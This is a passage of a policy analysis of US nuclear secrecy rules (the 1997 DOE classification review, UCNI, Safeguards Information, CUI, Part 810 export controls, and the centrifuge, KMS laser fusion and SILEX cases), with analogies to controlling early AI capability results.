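The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) gives the results of a subject-by-subject review of the classification guides, led by Albert Narath. The group wanted every classification to rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". It recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stricter protection for 137 others. Members of the public had urged the department to build "high fences" around the truly sensitive subjects and release much of the rest, and the group concluded that protecting those subjects was as necessary as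 releasing the others.

It proposed that DOE either create a new label, "CRIT", for the most sensitive Restricted Data or raise that data to Top Secret. A new label would work only if other agencies recognised it, while Top Secret procedures would be burdensome, especially on computers. Either way, somebody would have to find and re-mark the relevant material in existing documents.

The group also described how secrecy spreads from one fact to others. The government wanted to hide the size of its nuclear stockpile, so it classified figures from which someone might estimate it, including production levels, the unit costs of weapons and reactor power levels. This made it hard for the public to debate environmental and safety questions at the plants. Secrecy might spread in the same way under a rule that restricted every AI result from which someone could infer a dangerous capability.

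The group proposed a narrower rule for laboratory experiments related to weapons. Officials would judge how closely an experiment resembled a weapon. The experiment would be unclassified if its size, shape, materials or energy source differed significantly from a weapon's and its proportions revealed no design information. Like Pistillo and Stix's zoning, this is a test of closeness, but it relies on officials who already know what a finished weapon looks like.

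The group also asked Congress for three changes to the Act. Restricted Data would cover only data "designated by the Secretary of Energy", which would end born secrecy. Other categories would absorb FRD. DOE would gain the power to reclassify information it had already declassified, which the group thought would make officials less timid about releasing information. Richard Meserve, writing for a DOE advisory panel (Meserve (1997)), also supported amending the Act so that information would become classified only through an affirmative act by the government.

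The review led to many declassifications, but by 2001 DOE reported that new ones had become much rarer. Congress has kept the words "all data" in the definition.

### Slow release and its costs

Nobody can recall a secret once it is published. The power to reclassify would help if few people had noticed a mistake, but it could not retrieve the copies they had made. This is the strongest reason for releasing nuclear information slowly, and it applies especially to weapon designs, which do not become harmless with age. The National Research Council observed that old and simple designs had become more worrying after the Cold War. The Soviet Union had no use for them, but a less advanced country or a terrorist group might. Narath's group wrote that "there is no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design". An automatic expiry date would suit military plans and shipping dates much better,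 since these lose most of their value once the event has passed.

Secrecy can only delay the spread of some kinds of knowledge, however. Narath's group pointed out that an adversary cannot work out another government's plans independently, but skilled scientists anywhere can discover a fact of nature. Methods fall in between, because there may be several ways to reach the same result. By this reasoning, a finding that AI models can acquire some skill is hard to protect for long, since other developers can run similar tests. The method used to produce the skill may be easier to keep secret.

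Overclassification also weakens the protection of real secrets. A 1992 study for DOE, based on interviews across its sites, found "an almost universal belief" that there was too much material to protect and that this interfered with guarding what mattered. In 1994 Congress concluded that the government could hold secrets more securely if it had fewer of them. These were judgments by people who worked with the system or supervised it, and neither the study nor Congress measured whether sites with fewer secrets had fewer leaks. The 1997 review found more concrete problems with rules that classified the presence of certain materials at certain sites. The rules were hard to follow literally and greatly complicated waste disposal and reporting.

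Classification also harms research. DOE wrote its rules for weapon design software when hardly anyone else had computers as powerful as its own. By the 1990s many research centres had them, and Narath's group thought that working with uncleared scientists could improve and check the department's methods. It also worried that the laboratories would struggle to recruit good scientists if they could not publish their work.

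Historians have had similar trouble with old military information. Fifty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, FRD restrictions still kept key records of the negotiations and settlement secret, although much of the information was available from sources outside the US government, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Recommendations for Transforming Declassification*. The Board, which advises the government on secrecy, said that agencies routinely refused requests for such records.

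Secrecy does harm mainly by restricting information that matters little to security, while the danger of irreversible harm from disclosure is greatest for a small number of design details. Classifying less information but protecting it more strictly would address both problems, but officials have little incentive to classify less. An official who releases the wrong fact may cause a disaster, whereas withholding a harmless one hurts strangers. For this reason, the National Research Council wanted to shift the burden of proof to whoever wanted to keep a fact secret.

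Officials can also release a subject in stages, so that a mistake at any one step reveals less. In 1955 the only unclassified facts about the government's fusion power programme were its existence and where the work was taking place. Four years later the government declassified all of it. DOE can also classify a new discovery in a subject it has already opened, unless the information is already widespread in the open literature.

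## Nuclear information that is controlled but not classified

The classification system does not protect information that falls short of Confidential. Congress added two sections to the Atomic Energy Act to protect some nuclear information below that level. Section 147, which the U.S. Code dates to June 1980, covers Safeguards Information (SGI), which describes how companies guard nuclear plants and materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, controls SGI. Section 148, added in December 1981, covers Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), which comes from the government's defence programmes. The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for UCNI.

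### Why Congress added a lower tier

The wording of the two sections suggests that one reason for them was the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers records that another statute specifically protects. Without such a statute, an agency had no sure way to withhold an unclassified drawing of the alarms at a plutonium plant. Section 148, printed in the U.S. Code as *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021), refers to this exemption in its first sentence.

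Section 148 also covers weapon designs that were once Restricted Data. Officials could not reclassify these designs, but the new section let them restrict the circulation of government copies of the most dangerous ones.

Finally, many people who need to know how a plant is protected lack clearances, including guards, local police and emergency crews. Classifying a security plan would have meant clearing all of them or leaving some uninformed.

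### How information becomes UCNI

The rules are in the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022). Officials must interpret them so as to apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or the common defence and security. Information is UCNI only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. It is government information, meaning that the US government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
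2. It concerns atomic energy defence programmes, such as making nuclear weapons or the material for them.
3. Its subject is the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security of those facilities or of nuclear material, or the design, manufacture or use of weapons and components that were once Restricted Data.
4. It meets the adverse-effect test.
5. No exemption applies.

The first criterion excludes private work, which can be Restricted Data under the born-secret reading. An engineer who designs an enrichment plant without any government money, data or technology has not produced UCNI, however dangerous the design is. A rule with the same limit would not cover many AI capability results, because companies produce them themselves.

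Under the adverse-effect test, officials must reasonably expect that unauthorized release would significantly harm public health and safety or the common defence and security. The harm must come about through a significantly greater likelihood of either:

- illegal production of a nuclear weapon; or
- theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear material, equipment or facilities.

Officials have to show that releasing a document would make it significantly more likely that someone would build a weapon or rob a plant, but not that the document would enable anyone to do so. Neither a tiny increase in the chance of a catastrophe nor a large increase in the chance of a trivial theft would be enough.

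"Illegal" production means production that violates domestic law or international law such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test therefore mainly concerns terrorists and countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. A fact that would only help Russia improve its existing arsenal could be Restricted Data, but probably not UCNI.

Four kinds of information are exempt from the rules on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI): Safeguards Information, personal health information (including radiation exposure data), information about transporting low-level radioactive waste, and basic scientific information. Basic scientific information means the results of research that seeks fundamental understanding with no practical application in view. The Restricted Data rules only presume that basic science is open, whereas the UCNI rules exempt it completely.

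Suppose the engineer's report on component K also includes a drawing of the plant's alarm cables, as part of the general description that the Director would probably leave unclassified. Nobody could learn how to produce nuclear material from the drawing, but a saboteur could use it. It is government information about the security of a defence plant, and no exemption applies, so DOE could control it if its release would make sabotage significantly more likely. Release probably would not have that effect if anyone can see the cables from a public road.

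### Who decides, and who may read it

The Department of Energy (DOE) writes guidance on which specific information is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), and employees called Reviewing Officials apply it to documents. They must pass a test before taking the role and again after three years to keep it. The forbidden motives for controlling information as UCNI, such as hiding lawbreaking, are much the same as those for classifying it as Restricted Data.

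A Reviewing Official first checks whether the public can already find the document, for example in a library or with an ordinary internet search. If so, DOE cannot control that document, but it can still control the same information in another document that few people have seen.

The regulation also requires a quarterly report on any information that DOE has newly designated as UCNI. The report must explain why each designation protects no more than necessary.

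Nobody needs a clearance to read UCNI. A reader must need the information for official duties or other work that the government has authorized, and must belong to an eligible group. For US citizens these groups are broad:

- federal, state, local and tribal officials
- members of Congress and their staff
- emergency crews
- government contractors, including companies that need the information to bid for a contract
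- members of organisations that have a formal agreement with the government

The list of eligible foreigners is shorter, although DOE can approve others for a particular activity. Anyone who receives UCNI in this way may pass it to another eligible person who needs it.

People outside these groups can apply for limited access to specific information. They must give their personal details and explain their purpose. An official considers how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to leak it or use it illegally. DOE must answer within 30 days or say when it will answer. Someone with limited access may not share the information with anyone.

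The physical protection is modest. A locked desk drawer is enough for storage, and people may send documents by first-class mail in a single opaque envelope. Electronic copies need encryption in transit.

A person can break the rules negligently or deliberately. The maximum civil penalty was $278,786 per violation in the January 2022 edition of the regulation, and DOE regularly adjusts it for inflation. The department must prove its case at a hearing if the accused asks for one. The Attorney General can also prosecute. Under the Act, as last amended in July 2024, a wilful violation carries up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

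UCNI has no expiry date. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the procedure for removing the control, as of June 2026, in *Determining that a document or material no longer contains or does not*. A Reviewing Official, or an official who handles public requests for records, consults the current guidance, decides that the document no longer contains UCNI and has the markings crossed out.

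The Department of Energy rewrote its internal security rules in August 2026. The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) cancelled its separate order on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) but left the UCNI regulation in force and referred staff to it.

### Safeguards Information and private companies

Section 147 covers detailed information about how a company guards and accounts for nuclear material, as well as the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The test closely resembles the one for UCNI but doesn't mention illegal weapon production. Disclosure must threaten significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress again asked for minimum restrictions and did not allow the NRC to withhold the routes and quantities of spent fuel shipments.

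The biggest difference is that SGI need not be government information. When a power company writes a security plan with its own staff and money, the sensitive details are SGI from the start. Everyone who produces or acquires SGI must protect it, and the NRC can fine violators even if they hold no licence.

However, the NRC's authority depends on licensing. Section 147 applies only to the security arrangements of companies that hold or are applying for a nuclear licence. These companies already need the government's permission to operate, so a duty to protect information is one more condition of working in a closely regulated business. Section 147 gives the NRC no general power over private nuclear research.

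The duty to protect Safeguards Information (SGI) can begin before a company applies for a permit. In 2025, Blue Energy, a private company, sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter saying that it intended to apply for a construction permit. Applicants for new reactors must assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, and the NRC treats the details of the aircraft they should assume as SGI. The NRC's *Order Imposing Safeguards Information Protection Requirements for Access to Safeguards Information* (April 2026) required Blue Energy to protect such information before it had applied for the permit.

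Access rules are stricter than for UCNI. A reader must need the information for their work and pass a background check, which normally includes fingerprinting and a criminal records search. They do not need a security clearance.

These rules may soon change. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would revise much of its security regulation. According to the NRC's announcement, the proposal covers organisations that handle classified and safeguards information (SGI), and would replace several detailed requirements with performance standards. It is part of the NRC's work under Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to license reactors faster. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that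 the NRC had finalized under that order, so the existing SGI rules still applied at that point.

### The umbrella label and "Official Use Only"

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a government-wide label created in 2010, standardises how agencies handle sensitive information but gives them no new grounds for controlling it. An agency could mark an early AI capability result as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy already called for protecting or restricting that result.

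Some controlled unclassified information (CUI) follows a standard set of handling rules. Other kinds, known as "CUI Specified", follow the rules in the law that protects them. Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) is CUI Specified, according to the Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), a guide for headquarters staff. Employees must mark it as UCNI and must not add a CUI marking. If someone removes the UCNI from a document, a reviewer must check whether what remains is another type of CUI.

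The rules on Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) in the Code of Federal Regulations bind federal agencies directly, but companies and other outsiders only through contracts or similar agreements. Penalties for misuse depend on the law that covers each type of CUI, and agencies may also discipline their own staff.

Under guidance that ISOO (2026) issued in September, agencies must give all controlled unclassified information (CUI) a date or event after which they will stop controlling it. They must also let people who hold the information challenge its status.

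The Department of Energy (DOE) had its own label for sensitive unclassified information, "Official Use Only" (OUO). Its 2002 list of declassification decisions carried this marking and was not published. DOE set up a department-wide OUO system in 2003. DOE's *Official Use Only Information* defined the category as information whose release to the wrong person could damage governmental, commercial or private interests. Examples included contract bids, internal advice and social security numbers.

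In February 2022, the Department of Energy replaced its Official Use Only (OUO) marking with Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). It waived the requirement to re-mark old documents because it held so many that the work would have been extremely burdensome (Department of Energy, 2022). Documents in its files can keep their OUO markings, but anyone who reuses the information or sends it outside the department must check whether it qualifies as CUI and mark it correctly.

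### Export control of unclassified know-how

Part 810 of DOE's regulations also controls who may receive American nuclear knowledge, without making it secret. It implements section 57b of the Act, which forbids people under US jurisdiction from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad without authorization. Part 810 applies to private companies and to technology they developed themselves.

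An American engineer can discuss an unclassified reactor design with American colleagues and store it unmarked on an ordinary computer, but may need DOE's permission to explain it to a customer abroad. Teaching it to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export.

Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy*, a law firm's account of a 2015 overhaul of the rules, describes two kinds of permission. A general authorization covers most civilian nuclear assistance to approved destinations. Everything else requires a specific authorization, which DOE considers case by case. This includes the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment and reprocessing, even when it goes to friendly countries.

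The overhaul also reversed the default for unlisted countries. DOE had previously listed the countries to which exports needed specific authorization, and exports to other countries were generally allowed. It now lists the approved destinations, and exports to any other country need specific authorization.

The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list of generally authorized destinations. Thailand's addition in April 2026 brought the total to 51, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Companies can make generally authorized exports to these destinations without advance approval, but they must report them.

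Part 810 exempts public information and the results of fundamental research. It can slow the private transfer of know-how to a particular country, but it has no effect on knowledge already published in a journal.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | UCNI | SGI | CUI | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Release would significantly raise the likelihood of illegal weapon production, theft, diversion or sabotage | Release would significantly raise the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage | A law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection | A transfer of nuclear technology or assistance to a foreign recipient |
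| **Whose information** | The government's | Mainly that of nuclear licensees and applicants | The government's, including information that others produce or hold for it | Anyone's, if they are under US jurisdiction |
| **Access** | Need to know and membership of an eligible group | Need to know and a background check | A lawful government purpose, plus any special rules for that type | General authorization for most civilian technology to 51 destinations; specific authorization otherwise |
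| **Penalty** | Civil fines; up to 2 years in prison, or 20 with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | Civil fines and the same prison terms | Whatever the underlying law provides; workplace discipline | Civil fines; up to 10 years in prison, or life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| **Exit** | An official finds that the document no longer contains UCNI | The information no longer meets the definition | A set date or event, or an earlier decision by the agency | Publication, or authorization of the transfer |

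### What these tiers do for partial knowledge

The lower tiers cover some information that is not classified. For example, officials can restrict a guard schedule because it could help a thief obtain nuclear material, even though it would not help anyone design a weapon.

The adverse-effect test for UCNI is not clearly easier to meet than the test for Confidential, even though these tiers look like the weaker grade that a scheme for early AI results would need. Nuclear information is Confidential if its release would cause "undue risk", whereas UCNI requires both a significant harm and a significant increase in the likelihood of that harm. UCNI does place a much lighter burden on the people who use it. They need no clearance or safe, and they can share it with a local fire chief.

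A UCNI-style tier for AI would therefore suit a result that noticeably raises the likelihood of harm and that many people without clearances need to know about. A distant precursor, such as a finding that a model has slightly better hand-eye coordination (from Pistillo and Stix's example of the thief), would fail the adverse-effect test, and would be exempt anyway if it came from basic research. Covering such findings would require a much lower threshold, which would also take in a large share of ordinary AI research.

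The test would also be harder to apply to AI. The UCNI regulation does not quantify a "significant" increase in likelihood, so officials rely on written guidance and their own judgment. They can picture how a burglar would use a floor plan, but an AI evaluator would often have to guess how a model's new skill might contribute to an attack that nobody has attempted.

Part 810 could be a model for a rule that depends less on such guesses. A government could let developers share a type of capability result freely with approved countries and require permission for others, without deciding that the result was dangerous in itself. The rule would not address domestic misuse, and it would work only for results the developer had not published.

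### Do the labels spread and confuse?

Critics complain that agencies invent too many labels for controlled but unclassified information and that nobody knows what they mean. The government has largely agreed. In *Executive Order 13556* (2010), President Obama wrote that the existing labels had led to inconsistent marking and "unclear or unnecessarily restrictive dissemination policies". The National Archives and Records Administration counted more than 100 different markings across the executive branch before the order.

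The government replies that a single label with common rules solves this problem. Under the 2010 order, officials must not designate information as CUI if they have significant doubt about whether they should. ISOO argues that consistent rules help agencies share information as well as protect it. Agencies must also justify waiving the marking rules, and in another notice from September 2026, ISOO promised to publish each agency's waivers on its website.

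This is a good answer to the confusion of 2010, but agencies have been slow to carry it out. DOE took more than eleven years to replace OUO in its written policy, and some of its contractors took longer. UCOR, which cleans up former nuclear sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, set 1 September 2026 as the date for its switch from OUO to CUI. Its *New CUI requirements are now effective* confirmed the change and cited DOE's 2022 order on CUI as the reason.

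DOE had cancelled that order four weeks earlier. UCOR was not necessarily wrong to follow it, because a cancelled order still binds a contractor until its contract is changed. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, from a physics laboratory that also works for DOE, records that the same order was removed from the laboratory's contract on 18 August, within weeks of UCOR introducing it. The underlying CUI regulation applied throughout, so the practical difference may have been small, but an employee who moved between the two sites could reasonably have been confused.

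A common label also does little to stop overuse. According to UCOR, any federal or contractor employee can compare a document from their own office with a list of categories and decide that it contains CUI. UCNI has stronger limits because Congress defined its subjects narrowly, usually only trained officials can apply it, and DOE has to justify each new kind of information it adds.

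## Early private research on centrifuges, laser fusion and laser enrichment

Under section 1045.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. The section also requires DOE to announce each such decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not give any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

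DOE adopted these limits in 1998. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of Steven Aftergood's Secrecy News newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that DOE did so after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. Before 1998, officials controlled private research by other means, including permits, secrecy orders on patents and simple requests.

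### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or weapons. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them, partly because they kept breaking down. Research resumed after the war, and by the 1950s much of it was open. West German and Dutch scientists wanted to make reactor fuel, and the Germans published widely. The Soviet Union had its own programme, which relied on captured scientists. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, briefed American officials after his release and then reproduced his work on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

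The Atomic Energy Commission had released some of its own centrifuge findings. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified records, the Commission could still classify centrifuge technology that "could reasonably be used for the production of large quantities of U-235", the kind of uranium needed for weapons. The later rule for other enrichment methods is very similar. It lets work stay unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for practical output.

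The Commission acted on this exception in 1960 because of a forecast. That February, Union Carbide, a Commission contractor, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapon-grade material in about five years, and a non-industrial country with outside help in about eight. Nobody in the West had built a centrifuge plant at the time. A plant would need a great many linked machines, and Union Carbide reported that it had seen no sign of anyone successfully running even two together.

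Centrifuge technology was closer to practical use than the absence of a plant suggested. Union Carbide began its own development project later in 1960. According to the historian Scott Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people had a linked set of machines working efficiently within 15 months.

The Commission decided to classify, with the support of Secretary of State Christian Herter. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, shows that some officials had little confidence in the decision. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told members of Congress that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was "worth trying". Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, predicted that secret German nuclear research would make other countries suspect a bomb programme, and that German industry might refuse to cooperate.

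American secrecy would achieve little while the Germans and Dutch worked in the open, so in July 1960 American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for help in keeping the work secret. To their surprise, the Germans were receptive. The British had already classified their work. The Germans did so that autumn, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. Officials later called this unwritten arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

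Somebody leaked the talks to a trade publication within weeks, and in October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons. Burr notes that the coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

The agreement covered only new developments, so a lot of earlier work stayed public. British experts thought someone could build an inefficient plant from what the Germans had already published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, pointed out that the practical know-how was still unpublished, and the American negotiators came to see this as the part worth protecting.

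### How American companies lost access to centrifuge research

Several American companies asked to begin centrifuge research in 1960, and some, including General Electric and Dow Chemical, wanted to do it without classification. According to Hewlett's study for the U.S. Congress, European companies had done much of the recent work, and the Commission did not refuse outright, since refusing would have put American companies at a disadvantage in a market the government wanted them to win.

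The Commission therefore offered permits to see classified centrifuge data. A company with a permit had to follow the security rules, give the Commission all its own technical data and let the government use its inventions for a royalty. The staff then noticed that a company that did not want the Commission's data had no reason to apply for a permit, so the rules would not bind it. Several companies objected to the draft regulation, questioning the need for classification and the Commission's claim to their data. The final version, which took effect in April 1961, applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".

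Hewlett reads this as born secrecy in practice. The Commission assumed that any private centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, and imposed its conditions at the start rather than waiting for a company to discover something sensitive.

By 1963 the staff were also concerned about devices that some companies were developing for non-nuclear purposes but that would be useful in producing nuclear material. Many of the companies' engineers had previously worked on classified projects. The staff feared that leaving these devices alone would encourage others to take their ideas to private industry and so speed up the spread of weapons. They preferred to tell the public plainly that private work could be Restricted Data.

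Four companies received permits for centrifuge research. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked them to stop, and Quist records that they complied. In a law review article that the House committee reprinted with Hewlett's study, M. M. Cheh warns that a company with such a permit may lose its own information if the government ends the permit.

In January 1967, a Commission task force argued that advanced American centrifuge technology could increase the number of nuclear powers and speed their emergence. According to Burr, no more than about 600 people had ever held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method. But the task force conceded that a country could make "significant progress" using only unclassified information.

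The harm done by the policy is hard to quantify. The companies gave up their research, and the government kept its monopoly on enrichment. In *Physics Today* in 1973, Abajian, the chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, and his assistant Fishman blamed heavy classification and direct government control for an expected shortage of enrichment capacity. They had a commercial interest in saying so, though others in the nuclear industry also worried about the shortage. The German centrifuge scientist Wilhelm Groth had warned the Commission in 1960 that state secrecy would discourage research and investment.

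### Did secrecy slow the spread of centrifuges?

Other countries did build centrifuges. The Soviet Union already had them and passed the technology to China before American officials realised. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain formed a consortium, URENCO, and were enriching uranium on an industrial scale by the 1970s. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from URENCO's Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons, and Khan's network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

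McCone's attempt may still have slowed the spread of centrifuge technology. Khan's theft came about fifteen years after the agreement, and without the agreement he might not have needed to steal anything. In 1954 the Allied authorities in occupied West Germany blocked the sale of three small centrifuges to Brazil, but the Brazilians bought them a few years later, once the Germans could decide for themselves. Without controls, German firms might later have sold much better machines.

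Union Carbide's revised 1964 estimates, in documents from the National Security Archive, come closest to measuring how long secrecy could delay other countries. The company judged that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a plant on its own, but five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. A less industrial country would need about nine years on its own, or seven with that knowledge. These estimates imply that keeping American work secret would delay a plant by two or three years. However, they are a contractor's guesses, and the estimate for an industrial country working alone had risen from five years to eight since 1960.

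Pakistan also needed equipment, which Khan's associates had to buy through secret networks, so export controls and the difficulty of making the machines probably caused some of the delay. Kemp doubts that stolen designs helped Iran much. He argues that Iran could have made better progress with the simpler Soviet type of centrifuge than with the Dutch-based designs Khan supplied.

### Laser fusion at KMS

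Laser fusion uses lasers to release fusion energy from a small amount of fuel. It could one day generate power, but some of the physics is relevant to hydrogen bombs. KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, pursued it in the late 1960s and 1970s using ideas from the physicist Keith Brueckner. *Born secret* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, uses KMS as its main example of researchers who ran into restrictions under the Atomic Energy Act while working on what they thought were their own ideas.

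The earliest firm date for control is 16 October 1970, when the government put a secrecy order on Brueckner's patent application, forbidding him to disclose the invention. The government lifted the order on 9 October 1974, based on a Commission classification guide for laser fusion.

The record is less clear about when the Commission first restricted the subject. According to a footnote in the House report that contains Hewlett's study, although people often discussed laser fusion in the late 1960s, the crucial concepts "were not classified by the AEC until 1972". "Classified" is probably a slip for "declassified". The sentence makes little sense otherwise, and its source is a June 1974 *Scientific American* article on laser fusion, which could hardly have appeared if the Commission had made the central ideas secret two years earlier.

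KMS was very far from building a power plant when these restrictions began. The first laser fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target took place in December 2022 at the US government's National Ignition Facility. Running the lasers still took much more energy than the experiment released.

Nobody seems to have made a formal decision about KMS of the kind the 1998 rule now requires. Instead, the government controlled the company's work through the patent system and the Commission's own guides. Bryan Siebert, a former director of DOE's classification office, told Secrecy News that officials had considered some of the company's technology classified "a long time before SILEX". He also said that a widely available account of the case was "inaccurate in many ways", so its details may be unreliable.

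Some of the science remained open throughout, and the 1972 opening let researchers discuss the basic approach. But the boundary between open and classified work was still unsettled in April 1979, when DOE received a study on how far the government should control this research. The study panel consulted Brueckner, among other experts. Laser fusion scientists still wanted more openness from Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's Openness Initiative in the 1990s, according to Secrecy News (2021). DOE declassified much of the field in that decade.

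In the late 1950s, the government opened research on the other main approach to fusion power, which confines the fuel with magnets. The current regulation presumes that this research is unclassified, but laser fusion appears on neither of the regulation's lists of presumptions. Both approaches were early attempts at the same civilian goal, so their distance from a working power plant cannot explain the difference. The government restricted laser fusion more tightly because of how much it might reveal about weapons.

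KMS lost time and control over its own inventions because of secrecy. Soviet and French laboratories had their own laser fusion programmes by the early 1970s despite the American restrictions. Nobody has yet built a laser fusion power plant, so it is impossible to say whether those restrictions delayed one.

### SILEX

In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX), a method of enriching uranium. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. A notice in the Federal Register (2001) on 26 June 2001 announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified information about "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data.

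*Laser Isotope Separation*, an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World, cites a Greenpeace report that DOE classified SILEX in 1996, after the agreement with USEC, rather than in 2001. Both dates could be right if the companies began protecting the work in 1996 and the Secretary made the formal decision in 2001. The official notice mentions only the 2001 decision, so that date is safer.

DOE worried that a cheaper way to make reactor fuel might also be a cheaper way to make weapon material. After nine years of development, the process had not reached commercial use. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a company led by General Electric and Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. Twelve years later the technology was still being tested. The commission's *Global Laser Enrichment LLC Classified Matter Protection Environmental Assessment*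 describes the technology's current holder as operating a test loop to prepare the process for industrial use.

The classification was narrow. The notice named the process, its inventor and its buyer, and the public could still learn roughly how the process worked. In 2007, FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* pointed to a public paper from Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, that described the process in some new detail.

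A DOE official called the decision "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had good reason to cooperate because they wanted to develop the process in the United States and sell to its nuclear industry. But the project required a new agreement between the United States and Australia, and the developers have had to guard classified material ever since. In 2024 Global Laser Enrichment needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to end the required security measures at a facility where it no longer wanted to keep classified material.

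No other country has announced a commercial SILEX plant, but this is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because the technology's owners had not built one by 2024 either. Arms control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, opposed the Wilmington licence, arguing that the process raised distinctive proliferation concerns. Classification can protect the details of the process, but a successful plant would show other countries that the method is worth pursuing.

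### Is SILEX the only case?

SILEX was the first use of the 1998 rule and appears to be the only one DOE has announced. But the government had treated private work as Restricted Data before. Secrecy News called SILEX unique, then published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of DOE's classification office, told Aftergood of at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment. Siebert named KMS as another case.

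Weston-Dawkes also described "a long history" of officials approaching people in the private sector whose work might need review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to contact it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. The number of researchers who came forward and what the Commission told them are not public.

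The answer therefore depends on what counts as a use of the power. SILEX is the only known case with a formal, published decision by the Secretary. If permits, patent orders and official requests also count, there are at least four cases: centrifuges, KMS, the other laser process and SILEX.

### What the episodes can support

| Technology | When control began | State of the work at that point | What happened later |
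|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | 1960–61 | Single machines worked, but nobody in the West was known to have linked them | Industrial plants in Europe by the 1970s; theft and spread to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea |
| Laser fusion | By October 1970 | Research ideas and a patent application | First net energy gain from a target in 2022; no power plant |
| SILEX | 2001, or possibly 1996 | Nine years of development, or four | Still using a test loop in 2024 |

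The government judged poorly how soon early research would mature, though it is hard to see how anyone could have done much better. A small team solved the main centrifuge problem in little more than a year, while laser fusion and SILEX have taken decades. A rule that restricts research once it looks promising will apply to many projects that remain unproven for a generation, burdening their developers the whole time. The restrictions on laser fusion and SILEX may have been justified even so, because laser fusion research could have revealed something about weapons without ever producing power, and SILEX may still succeed.

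Of the three technologies, only the centrifuge has been used on a large scale, so only its history offers much evidence about whether secrecy slows other countries down. That history suggests that secrecy can delay the spread of practical know-how for some years but cannot stop capable countries from reaching the same result. Glenn Seaborg, who succeeded McCone as chairman, took a similar view in a 1965 speech that Quist quotes: "Science cannot for long be kept under lock and key." Yet the Commission he led shut down private centrifuge research at around that time. The shutdown is consistent with his view if the aim was to gain a few years, which may be very valuable if governments use them to build other safeguards.

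By the time the four governments agreed to keep centrifuge research secret, German scientists had already published much of the basic research, so secrecy could protect only the know-how and later work. Earlier secrecy would have protected more, but it would have restricted open university research that nobody yet had much reason to fear.

All three episodes depended on the developers' cooperation. The centrifuge companies stopped when the Commission asked them to, and the owners of SILEX did not object. The developers needed the government as a regulator, as a source of data or for access to the American market. An AI company that finds a worrying capability in its own model may not need the government in the same way, so the developers' ready cooperation is a poor guide to how it would respond.

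The known cases are also a selective sample. Two of the three concern uranium enrichment, and all three became public because somebody published a notice, disputed a restriction or declassified the records. If officials quietly persuaded an inventor to abandon a dangerous idea in 1975, and nobody else ever had it, that would be a major success for the system, but it would probably still be secret. We would be just as unlikely to know about an inventor who gave up a harmless idea for the same reason.

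## Secrets assembled from public pieces

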